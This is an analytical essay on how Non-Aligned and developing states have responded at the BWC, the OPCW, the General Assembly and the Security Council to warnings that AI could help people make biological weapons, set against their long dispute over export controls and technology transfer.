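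The group's position on AI within the BWC has been harder to pin down since 2023. At the August 2025 session of the Working Group, Uganda's statement for the group included a section on science and technology (CBW Events, 2025), but the group did not submit a working paper on the subject. Russia submitted the only one, on principles for the science mechanism. Developing states also spoke in other groupings, with South Africa representing the African Group and China speaking for itself, Brazil and Pakistan. Most speakers supported the draft proposals at least in principle, but delegations mainly interested in security focused on new threats, and their overall positions on the treaty largely predicted what they said about science.

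The movement's members have said more about AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Uganda delivers their joint statements with China there. In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) and China said they highly valued AI's place on the organisation's agenda. They commended a conference in Rabat that had explored "both opportunities and risks that AI poses to the Convention". They gave more space to a workshop in Shanghai that June, which had taught participants to use AI in peaceful chemistry, and credited the workshop with helping the Global South "to participate in global governance on AI".

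In March 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) and China told the OPCW's Executive Council that "the time is opportune for the OPCW to elaborate a comprehensive strategy" on emerging technologies, particularly AI. They also wanted more contact between governments and the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, and described AI as strategically important for the future of all parties. They praised the Shanghai workshop again, but this time the passage on AI did not mention risks or the Global South's part in governing the technology. These omissions are not enough to show a change of mind, since any comprehensive strategy would have to cover risks and the two texts were written for different meetings.

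Both statements also contain a paragraph on terrorism, in which the states condemned any use of chemical weapons by non-state actors, expressed deep concern about it, and asked the OPCW's staff to investigate reports. This paragraph comes more than thirty paragraphs before the passage on AI, and the states did not connect the two. The members were willing to address difficult subjects. The March text condemned Israel's attacks on Iran and, three paragraphs later, Iran's attacks on seven other Non-Aligned states. It therefore seems more likely that AI-assisted terrorism was not a priority for them than that they were avoiding it, though the texts alone are not enough to confirm this.

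The chemical treaty has a standing inspectorate, so it is also a test of the group's belief in verification. In March 2026 the same states were still asking for an end to "discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures", and they complained that considerable sums had left the OPCW's cooperation programme since 2018. Inspections may have made the treaty fairer in other ways, but they did not settle the dispute over transfers.

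The movement openly describes AI as a danger when the subject is nuclear weapons. New Vision's *NAM warns world slipping into deeper danger* (2026) quotes the Ugandan ambassador Adonia Ayebare on AI in nuclear command systems, where the movement wants "full and effective human control". In the same speech he defended every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy and asked for more technology sharing. Only the few governments that own nuclear weapons would have to act on the warning about AI, so few Non-Aligned members would have to change anything.

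### The AI warning seen from this position

The group is already familiar with the threat of biological terrorism. In 2019 it expressed deep concern about the use of biological agents as "an instrument of war and terror". In a national statement after the 2022 review conference, Bangladesh spoke of a growing possibility that "terrorists and other unauthorized non-state actors" could obtain weapons of mass destruction. In the same speech, it aligned itself with the movement's joint statement and asked for full implementation of Article X and more help for the least developed countries. Its diplomats evidently see the fear of terrorists and the demand for technology as connected.

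The Non-Aligned Movement said in 2019 that measures to reduce biological risks must not hamper legitimate peaceful work. It also said that effective international action had to be "universal, legally binding, and non-discriminatory" and could not succeed without stronger national capacity.

None of these statements applies the conditions to the AI biorisk warning or dismisses it, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would pass the test of equal treatment because it would bind every state alike, but it would offer nothing under Article X. A delegation could support the ban as harmless and ask what equipment or training came with it, or it could withhold support until it got an answer. The demands that Bangladesh combined in one speech make withholding support plausible, but neither Bangladesh nor the group has done so on this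 issue.

Common standards for testing AI models would probably meet more resistance. Most governments would depend on results produced by others, which would resemble the export control arrangement the group objects to, where a few technically advanced states judge the risk and the rest must accept the decision. This comparison is also an inference and does not appear in any joint statement quoted above.

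The warning also shifts attention from governments to individuals. The 2001 protocol would have relied largely on states declaring their facilities and on visits to them, and a novice working alone with an AI model would not appear in any declaration. If that person is the main danger, the obvious remedies lie with suppliers, who can check customers, refuse to supply equipment, or limit what a model will answer. Delegations that have fought supplier controls for decades have reason to notice this. The group concluded from advances in synthetic biology that the world needed a binding protocol, and it could say the same about AI. That argument would be stronger if the threat were a government using AI in a secret programme than if it were a lone terrorist.

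Some delegations may also be uncomfortable with the source of the warnings. The companies asking for urgent common rules are based in the United States, which ended the protocol talks in 2001 and whose sanctions Cuba, Iran and Venezuela call a breach of Article X. The companies did not make those decisions, and Amodei wants the kind of verification between states that Washington opposes. It is unknown whether diplomats in Geneva distinguish the companies from the US government.

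The choice of the Security Council has a clearer precedent in Resolution 1540, which Pakistan, then a member, voted for despite misgivings about the Council writing laws for every state. In later summit documents, the movement's leaders cautioned the Council against doing so and asked for the General Assembly to take up the question of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, so that all states could take part. A ban adopted by the Council could bind all states within days, without the consensus that the BWC requires. That speed is an advantage to someone who expects dangerous AI models within a year or two, but on the movement's stated view of the Council's powers, even a delegation that agreed with the whole ban would have reason to object to the Council imposing it.

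## India's resolutions on science and technology

Every year the General Assembly, where the movement's leaders would rather settle such questions, adopts a resolution drafted by India and titled "Role of science and technology in the context of international security and disarmament". In 2004 the text included the Non-Aligned complaint about export controls, and nearly every Western government voted against the resolution. Since 2017 the Assembly has adopted it without a vote, and Germany, Australia and Israel now sponsor it. The yearly report requested in the resolution discusses AI and biological weapons, which makes it one of the few places where Western and Non-Aligned states have agreed to have the subject raised.

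### From a report to a quarrel over exports

India first brought the subject to the First Committee in 1988, according to UNODA. Its delegate warned that miniaturisation, lasers, large-scale computing and new uses of nuclear explosive power were changing the security environment. That December the Assembly voted 129 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to follow scientific developments with military potential and report in 1990. The report covered nuclear, space, materials and information technology, and biotechnology. Experts wrote papers on each field, and participants at a conference in Sendai, Japan, discussed them.

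By 2004 India had changed how it used the item. The main demand in the draft it introduced that October was that all interested states negotiate "universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines" for transfers of dual-use goods, and the draft did not request a report. In the preamble, the sponsors objected to "ad hoc and exclusive export control regimes", which they said tended to hold back developing countries, and cited two recent Non-Aligned conferences in support.

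For decades, India was one of the main targets of the export controls it was criticising, because it had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after that test.

The committee approved the draft by 101 votes to 49, with 17 abstentions. The United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2004), the committee's report to the Assembly, lists every state on each side. The 49 opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Most of the 101 supporters were developing countries, including China and Brazil, although both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

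The developing world was not quite united. Argentina, Chile and South Africa abstained, as did Russia, Japan, Ukraine and several former Soviet republics. Only two months earlier, South Africa had hosted one of the two Non-Aligned conferences cited in the draft. It also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which coordinates export controls on missiles. Its diplomats may have hesitated to condemn arrangements their country had joined, but the record does not include their reasons.

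After 2006 the Assembly adopted no resolution on the item for eleven years, though it stayed on the agenda. India revived the text in 2017, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 72/28.

The Permanent Mission of India to the UN proposed a Panel on Science and Security that would meet over two years and assess fields including synthetic biology and AI. It would have up to 18 independent experts from research, industry, policy, law and ethics, chosen with attention to geographical balance. India's delegate urged an approach that began from humility, saying "we don't know and we don't even know what we don't know". In the resolution, the Assembly instead requested a report from the Secretary-General, as it had in 1988, and it has requested one every year since.

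### The texts of 2004 and 2024

The United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2024) contains the later text, which has the same opening clause as the 2004 text but mostly differs after that.

| Subject | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Progress "needs to be maintained and encouraged" | The same words |
| Military use | Concern that it can improve advanced weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction | States should "remain vigilant" about developments that could endanger international security |
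| Technology transfer | Important for states' economic and social development, and something to promote | A "need to continue the exchange of technologies for peaceful uses" |
| Rules on transfer | All interested states should negotiate new universal guidelines | States should regulate transfers under existing obligations, because of the risk of proliferation by "States or non-State actors" |
| Export regimes | Concern at "ad hoc and exclusive" regimes | No mention |
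| Non-Aligned documents | Two conferences cited | No mention |
| Secretary-General's report | No mention | Takes note of the latest and requests another |
| BWC | No mention | Notes the decision to work towards a science mechanism |
| Technology for disarmament | States invited to share it | The same, with verification added |

In 2004 the sponsors presented the spread of technology mainly as something that developing countries needed and others were obstructing. The 2024 text does not use the phrases "dual-use" or "developing countries". It describes technology transfer as both a right and a source of risk, and it now includes private persons and groups among those who might misuse the technology.

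The negotiators agreed on this wording partly because three clauses on transfer use the phrase "in accordance with relevant international obligations" without naming the obligations. An exporting government can read the phrase as a reference to Article III of the BWC and an importing government as a reference to Article X, so both can support it without settling their dispute over refused licences.

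The 2024 text refers to emerging technologies, autonomous weapons and the "accelerating pace of technological change", but does not mention artificial intelligence by name. AI appears in the Secretary-General's report, whose contents states do not negotiate.

### Who sponsors it now

India's 2004 draft had 32 sponsors, all developing countries, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia and North Korea. Its 2024 draft had 44 sponsors, only eight of which had sponsored the 2004 draft: India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Mauritius, Singapore and Sri Lanka.

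Twenty of the states that sponsored the 2024 draft had voted against the 2004 text, including Australia, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. Japan, Kyrgyzstan and Uruguay, which had abstained in 2004, also sponsored the 2024 draft. The United States, Britain and France did not sponsor it, but they did not ask for a vote.

About a third of the 2024 sponsors belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, including Bolivia, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, so the change in sponsorship was not simply a move from South to North. Venezuela evidently did not see supporting India's text as a concession in its dispute over sanctions. Cuba, Iran and Pakistan no longer sponsor the resolution, but they have let it pass.

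### What bought the consensus

There is good evidence that the governments running export regimes stopped voting against India's resolution because India dropped its attack on those regimes, though this is only part of the explanation.

Western governments evidently objected to something in the text of India's 2004 resolution on science and technology, not to India as its sponsor. At the same session, the Assembly adopted without a vote another Indian resolution, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

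A closer comparison comes from autumn 2021, when China introduced its resolution criticising restrictions on peaceful uses and the First Committee split over it. India's text had no such criticism, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 6 December, according to the United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2021). This suggests that complaints about export controls could still divide the committee. But China was a more controversial sponsor than India, so the comparison does not show how much of the split was due to the wording and how much to the sponsor.

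The references to Non-Aligned documents would probably have prevented consensus by themselves. In 2025 the movement's members submitted their usual resolution on disarmament and development, which mentioned the final document of their 2024 summit in Kampala. Israel requested a separate vote on that paragraph. The committee kept it by 112 votes to 3, with 49 abstentions, and then adopted the whole resolution by 172 to 1. These figures come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Israel's delegate said that many countries had not helped write the Kampala document and did not agree with its content.

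A resolution that leaves out export controls can still fail to win consensus. The Netherlands and South Korea's 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain did not cover export licences, yet five states voted against it and five abstained, with 163 in favour. The US delegate called it a step towards "a global governance regime" for AI. Russia objected that it promoted a Western idea of responsible use and exaggerated the risks, and Iran said the word "responsible" was ambiguous and restrictive. India's resolution avoids these objections because it does not set out principles for using any technology.

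India's own position had also changed, and it could hardly keep asking the Assembly to deplore export control regimes that it was applying to join. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016. In December 2017, the month the Assembly adopted resolution 72/28, it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and it joined the Australia Group the following month. Only the Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept India out, with China the most prominent objector.

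The timing makes it likely that India's accession to the export regimes removed much of its motive for raising the complaint, as well as an obstacle to consensus. However, no Indian statement quoted here gives this as the reason for the new text, and India's 2017 speech did not mention the regimes. If the inference is right, the resolution is weaker evidence of a bargain between North and South than the list of sponsors suggests. India, a large developing country, gained part of what it had once demanded for everyone by joining the regimes, which Niger or Cuba could not easily do.

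### The 2025 resolution and its critics

India tabled its text again in October 2025. In the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India on the Thematic Debate* (2025), India's delegate called the Secretary-General's report the UN's "flag-ship product" and credited it with helping the UN Disarmament Commission to discuss emerging technologies. The committee adopted the draft without a vote on 6 November, after Burundi and Congo joined as sponsors from the floor. The full Assembly then adopted it, also without a vote.

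Most disarmament drafts that year passed less smoothly and required a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* describes a session marked by geopolitical tension and the erosion of arms control agreements.

Two explanations of position at the November meeting show how much disagreement remained. In one, the French delegate spoke for France, Britain and the United States. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate said that the rights mentioned in India's text were those in the BWC and the chemical and nuclear treaties, and that none of these treaties "recognizes a right to technologies" that would entitle one state to obtain them from another.

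That is a defensible reading of Article X, which does not oblige any particular supplier to sell, but it leaves out the duty to facilitate exchange. France and its partners wanted to prevent anyone from later citing the resolution to support the broader reading.

After the text passed, Iran's delegate accepted that some military applications of science could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and asked for a balance between preventing this and "the fullest possible exchange", the phrase in Article X. Iran repeated developing countries' concern about exclusive export regimes, called for guidelines negotiated by all states, and said the draft needed further changes to restore its balance. Nearly all of this had been in the text that India introduced in 2004 with Iran as a sponsor.

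However, Iran did not ask for a vote. It abstained on the resolution on military AI and voted against some of its paragraphs, so it was willing to oppose a text it disliked. It probably saw little harm in letting through India's resolution, which does not require Iran to do anything.

If India kept to its yearly practice, its next draft came before the committee between 30 October and 6 November 2026, the dates given in the timetable annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025).

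### What the Secretary-General reports on AI and biology

Guterres published his 2025 report under the resolution, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact*, on 22 July. It covers seven areas, from drones to materials science. AI has its own chapter, mostly about military uses and data. The chapter on biology and chemistry also discusses AI and warns of its biological risks in cautious terms.

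Guterres first describes benefits. AI is speeding up drug discovery and the analysis of biological data, and cheaper tools and remotely operated laboratories make research easier. He then writes that the same developments "could lower barriers to the development of biological and chemical weapons". Specialised design tools may help someone develop agents that get past existing safeguards, "in particular export control measures". Language models may help people find relevant materials and information, and could spread disinformation during a pandemic. AI might also reduce the training needed to develop weapons, "potentially lowering the expertise threshold".

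This is close to what the companies say, but Guterres uses "may" and "could" throughout and does not estimate how likely any of it is. He proposes neither a ban nor common testing. He notes that AI companies have begun "preliminary assessments" and that national safety institutes, which have done similar work, want member states to pay more attention.

His evidence was already old by then. For the company assessments, he cites two studies from January 2024, one by RAND, a US research organisation, and one by OpenAI. RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time, and OpenAI found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4. A diplomat relying on the report would have learned that companies were testing for the problem, but not that Anthropic and OpenAI had already tightened the protections on new models because of it.

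The passage about export controls could matter more to developing states. Control lists name particular pathogens and toxins, and a newly designed agent might not be on them. An exporting government could conclude that it needs broader controls, covering software, data or laboratory services. A critic of the Australia Group could reply that if the lists no longer stop their intended targets, they mainly burden legitimate buyers. Guterres does not address either argument.

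The UN Secretary-General's yearly overview cannot replace the science mechanism proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Secretary-General's staff do not assess individual technologies for the treaty's members or answer their questions.

### What the consensus commits states to

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, and the wording of India's is mild even compared with others. The Assembly invites states to apply science to disarmament, calls on them to be vigilant and to consult experts from industry and research, and encourages them to hold conferences. It assigns a specific task only to the Secretary-General, who must write another report.

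States do not endorse the report by adopting the resolution. The Assembly "takes note" of it, which under its 2001 decision on terminology expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The consensus is therefore not proof that the Non-Aligned members accept what Guterres wrote about AI and biological weapons. None of them challenged the passage when the committee adopted the resolution, but they had little reason to, and Iran's objections were about something else.

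The resolution does keep the subject on the agenda by guaranteeing a place every year for the Secretary-General's report. Heads of state also asked him to continue that report in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. The resolution also encourages the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters to keep working on science and technology. A report published by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the board's two-year programme on the subject, which covered gaps in governance and how the UN's disarmament bodies could anticipate new technologies.

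States also have common terms for the problem. A delegation raising AI and biology in Geneva can say that all UN members have recognised both the need to exchange peaceful technology and the risk of "proliferation by States or non-State actors". It would not first have to persuade Iran or the United States that either concern is legitimate. But the agreed wording would not help decide whether a particular laboratory should get its equipment or whether a company should restrict a model.

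India does not want the resolution to grow into a binding regime. Its delegate told the committee in 2025 that fast-moving technologies developed by national governments and industry are "not easily susceptible to governance on an inter-governmental plane". India preferred soft law (guidance without legal force) and several layers of regulation, with room for the priorities of governments and companies. This differs from the position of the Non-Aligned group, to which India belongs, which has long demanded a legally binding instrument in the BWC, though that demand concerns a different subject. India is closer to Altman's preference for national laws than to Amodei's ban and verification system.

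### India on terrorists and AI

India has been willing to discuss non-state actors. Since 2002 it has sponsored the yearly resolution on preventing terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the committee and then the Assembly again adopted it without a vote. Unlike the resolution on science and technology, it never needed changes to its text on export controls to win Western support.

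In the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India during the thematic debate* (2021), India's delegate told the First Committee that technologies such as machine learning and big data could make attacks more lethal. The delegate was mainly discussing cyberattacks and disinformation, but the next sentence addressed the use of such technologies in weapons of mass destruction and the risk that states and non-state actors would obtain them. India made this statement a year before ChatGPT was released, so its concern about machine learning and terrorists did not originate with the companies' current campaign.

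By 2024 the list included biology. The *Statement by India during the Thematic Debate* (2024), from India's Permanent Mission to the UN, includes biosciences and AI among the fields that bring "significant benefits" but may also challenge peace and security. This general remark about several technologies is much weaker than a claim that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon.

India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, spoke more directly in the Security Council on 24 November 2026, during an open debate on technology and conflict organised by Latvia. Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, says he told the Council that the risks of AI are real, that states should deal with them without hesitation, and that misuse by terrorists and non-state actors is a serious concern. His example was false or manipulated data that could distort decisions in a conflict. Amar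 Ujala does not report him mentioning biological weapons, so the speech supports the general concern about terrorists and AI but not the specific warning Amodei had given the same Council two months earlier.

In the same speech, Parvathaneni criticised a growing tendency to deny technology to others. He said countries were seeking strategic advantage through export controls and licensing, and that the Global South was being treated as a mere consumer, with no part in deciding how AI is developed, regulated and used. India wanted countries to cooperate on regulation, with an important role for the UN, while respecting national priorities and development needs.

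The complaint resembles the one India removed from its resolution, although India now belongs to three of the regimes it used to criticise. Membership lets India help write those regimes' lists but gives it no say over the controls that the United States sets on its own for advanced AI chips, which helps reconcile the two positions. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many such chips most countries, including India, could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Parvathaneni is not reported to have named any country.

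## The demand for a share in making AI rules

The Indian and Pakistani ambassadors, whose countries rarely agree at the UN, made much the same complaint in the Security Council on 24 November 2026. Pakistan's Syed Haider Shah warned against a few powerful countries monopolizing advanced technology. According to *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report, he said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not be used to deny other countries access. News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) quotes his call for all UN members to take part in the "democratic, inclusive and equitable development" of such technologies.

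Part of the complaint is that unequal power is a more pressing danger than AI-made weapons, because a handful of companies and countries already control AI, while such weapons are still only a possibility. The other part is that those companies and countries cannot write legitimate rules for everyone, whatever threat they name. A government could accept the AI biorisk warning in full and still refuse to let Anthropic, or Washington and Beijing, decide what to do about it.

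Concern about concentrated power extends beyond developing states. Guterres said in the November debate that the concentration of power "in a handful of countries and companies should worry us all", according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). In the United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Annalena Baerbock, the former German foreign minister who presided over the previous year's General Assembly, put concentration first among three challenges from AI. She said that most of the world, especially the Global South, was "left on the sidelines".

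### How developing members answered the company leaders

The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the Security Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Seven developing countries, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, held elected seats at the time: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

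Some AI company leaders had been calling for a slower pace at the frontier. Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, replied that efforts to pace the frontier should not become "a new form of gatekeeping", in the wording of Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion.

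This is the closest any developing member is reported to have come to calling AI safety a Northern agenda. But Dar was describing a possibility, and he was talking about the pace of AI development. Geo News does not report him mentioning biological weapons. He did mention misinformation and cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure by state and non-state actors.

Dar also accepted much of the companies' account of the danger. He said people must stay in control of AI systems and limit "the speed and nature of their future capabilities", as the report paraphrases him, which is a call for some kind of pacing. He objected to letting a few set the limits, telling the Council that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". The Pakistani press emphasised the other half of the speech, and The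 Express Tribune headlined its report *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

Dar's warning applies better to common testing standards than to Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons, because a test that only a few countries can run could also determine who gets access to a model. Dar did not draw this distinction himself.

The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or simply receive standards that they had little part in shaping. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes these remarks but does not quote her on biological weapons. The report is about developing countries' demand for a say, so it may have left out remarks she made about other risks.

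Congo's position in the AI economy helps to explain her emphasis. The country mines copper and cobalt, and its prime minister, Judith Suminwa, told the General Assembly that week that Congo rejected a model in which research, technology and most of the profits stay elsewhere. allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo* reports that a deadly Ebola outbreak was spreading in the east at the time. For Congolese ministers, the immediate biological danger was a natural outbreak. Equipment and trained staff would help against both natural outbreaks and biological weapons, though neither minister is reported to have made that connection.

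The press reports quoted here include nothing from the speeches of Bahrain, Colombia, Liberia, Panama or Somalia. The two speeches they quote show that inequality was prominent in some replies to the company leaders. Neither speaker rejected the biological warning, and the two speeches do not establish that the developing members as a group ignored it.

### The debate a year earlier

Council members had already heard the biological warning on 24 September 2025, when South Korea convened a debate on AI. Bengio told them that AI could help malicious actors by lowering the barriers to chemical and biological weapons, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He listed this as the second of three risks, after the risk that AI might concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies, countries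 or individuals. Guterres said that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons". He later asked governments to close the gap in AI capacity, and had proposed voluntary financing to help developing countries do so.

The leaders of several developing countries took up the gap. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", which he thought partnerships could help prevent. The phrase usually describes foreign companies' control over a country's data and digital services. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations AI required, which he took as a sign of weak laws in most African states. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked the Council to promote safeguards for human control over military AI. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, the source for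 these three accounts, does not report any of the three mentioning biological weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, spoke mainly about AI in warfare.

Attaf's figure matters for any ban because each government would have to enforce it at home. A state without AI legislation would have trouble applying a ban to the people and companies that use AI models there. It could already prosecute someone for making a biological weapon if its criminal law covers that, but it could do little about a model's safeguards.

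Other UN members spoke when the debate resumed, including Belarus, Guatemala and Singapore in the first resumed session and Brazil, El Salvador, Nepal, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in the second. The UN used speech-recognition software to transcribe both sessions, so individual words may be wrong, but the general meaning of each speech is clear.

| State | Closest reference to weapons of mass destruction | Main requests |
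|---|---|---|
| Belarus | None | AI open to every country; China's proposed AI organisation |
| Brazil | Faulty AI could affect such weapons and nuclear early warning | Human control over targeting; policy made in the General Assembly |
| El Salvador | Proliferation is an area of "very high sensitivity" | Human control; a Council discussion of how to respond |
| Guatemala | A red line against AI help in creating them | Multilateral rules, especially for military AI |
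| Nepal | AI in nuclear systems | A global framework; accountability for state and non-state actors |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Cooperation, national laws and investment |
| Singapore | AI in nuclear deterrence | A possible Council role in responding to AI incidents |
| Thailand | None | A UN framework with knowledge sharing and technology transfer |

None of the eight speakers used the word "biological". This is limited evidence of indifference, because ministers usually read prepared texts and could not easily have answered Bengio on the spot. The concept paper for the debate also emphasised military AI, and most speakers devoted much of their speeches to it.

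Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, came closest to the companies' concern. He suggested that the Council consider red lines against AI development that threatened international peace, such as AI that improves itself, copies itself without human control, or helps to create weapons of mass destruction. Guatemala, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had proposed something like Amodei's ban in the same chamber a year before he did. Its version would also be stricter for the companies, because it would apply to the developer whose model gave the help, while Amodei's ban on a use of AI would apply first to whoever misused the model.

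Belarus took the hardest line. Its foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, accused "the collective West" of trying to shut other countries out of AI and lead them into "an era of neocolonialism". He spoke of a new curtain made of silicon. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had used the same image earlier in the debate, but to warn of a technological divide that could open if countries failed to prepare, and he blamed no one for it. Belarus was under heavy Western sanctions, so the milder speeches from Thailand and Nepal are probably a better guide to what most developing governments would say.

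Thailand wanted technology transfer and rules that reduced risk without slowing progress. Nepal acknowledged that it lacked infrastructure and skills, relied on foreign platforms, and risked "being sidelined" without global rules. This argument for international regulation differs from the American view that such rules get in the way.

### Disagreement over the Security Council

Developing states that want a share in making AI rules disagree on where governments should write them. Brazil called the General Assembly "the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area". Nepal wanted the Council to act with unity, Guatemala thought the Council could set red lines, and Singapore said the Council might have to coordinate the response to a crisis caused by AI. All of these states would have more say in the Assembly, where each has a vote.

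Pakistan has tried to combine the two. In November 2026 Shah supported the Council's interest in new technologies but wanted its discussions to focus on operational matters such as peacekeeping. He thought wider questions about how countries develop and use technology belonged in forums with "universal participation under the UN auspices". Dar had said much the same in September. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would fall between these categories, since it concerns security but would also govern what citizens and companies in every country may do with a civilian technology.

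Control of the agenda is also part of the grievance, although the speeches rarely mention it. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea and France called the two debates in which developing states replied. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, so a developing country could have picked the topic and the speakers. The United Arab Emirates did so on a smaller scale in December 2023, when it and Albania organised an informal meeting on AI and hate speech.

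### What the General Assembly count shows

Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who presided over the 2026 General Assembly, said at the close of its general debate that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation counts 194 statements in total, so about two-thirds mentioned AI. The 2022 figure was low partly because that year's debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

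Rahman described what he had heard as governance questions about who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm. UN News, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, listed control, accountability and equitable access. Neither account sorts the 128 speeches by the risk discussed, so it is not known how many delegations spoke of biological weapons. A delegation that praised AI in hospitals counts the same as one that feared a pandemic. The figure is therefore good evidence that governments want a say in AI, but not of how they view the biological warning.

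Some speeches treated the danger and the inequality as a single problem. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly that badly governed AI could "expose critical systems" and leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Guterres compared AI with climate change and called both "the story of power". Days earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, with no obvious order of priority.

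Developing countries have an economic reason to want a say in AI rules. In August the World Bank said that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. In July the International Monetary Fund had estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in the right circumstances. The Straits Times reported both forecasts, which are far apart. A finance minister who believes something close to the World Bank's forecast would be reluctant to sign a safety rule that might delay access to AI, while one who believes the IMF's would have less to lose from a delay.

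President Trump, who has called AI risk a "hoax", gave the sharpest dismissal of it that week. He told the Assembly that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone had earlier said the same about global warming. Guterres and leaders from the Global South called for coordinated global action against AI threats. The leaders of developing countries in the Reuters report were closer than Trump to Amodei's view on whether the risks are real.

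### The G77, China and the summits

The G77's AI priorities center on development. At its September 2023 Havana summit on science and technology, members and China rejected "technological monopolies" and asked for the removal of sanctions that hamper access to technology. The group usually leaves weapons issues to the Non-Aligned Movement, so a G77 text that omits biological weapons is weak evidence that its members are unconcerned.

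China has centred its AI diplomacy on access. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and covered only civilian uses. A year later China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Dar told the Council that Pakistan was a founding member and described the plan as a step towards AI "for good, and for all".

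Beijing has taken the biological warning seriously at home. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a Chinese standards committee in September 2024, lists the danger that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need to know to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But China's ambassador told the Council that development and security should have equal weight, a message that suits countries that want technology. An organisation that China starts also has a legitimacy problem, because its members would need a real part in writing its rules. Dar praised it but, in the same speech, asked for universal forums under the UN.

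India used the AI summit it hosted to shift discussion towards development. Britain, South Korea and France had hosted the earlier summits, which produced only non-binding pledges. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about AI safety, and India and China both signed its declaration, which expressed particular concern about biotechnology. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. One working group dealt with sharing AI resources and another with safe and trusted AI, where biological risk would fit. These themes and working groups show what the hosts wanted to emphasise, but not what delegations said about biological weapons.

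The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026, comes closest to what Pakistan and Nepal have asked for. All 193 member states could take part, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists the subjects the Assembly assigned it, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source development. Biological weapons are not on the list, and the Assembly limited the Dialogue to the non-military domain. A private person's misuse of a commercial chatbot is not obviously military, so a delegation could raise it under safe AI.

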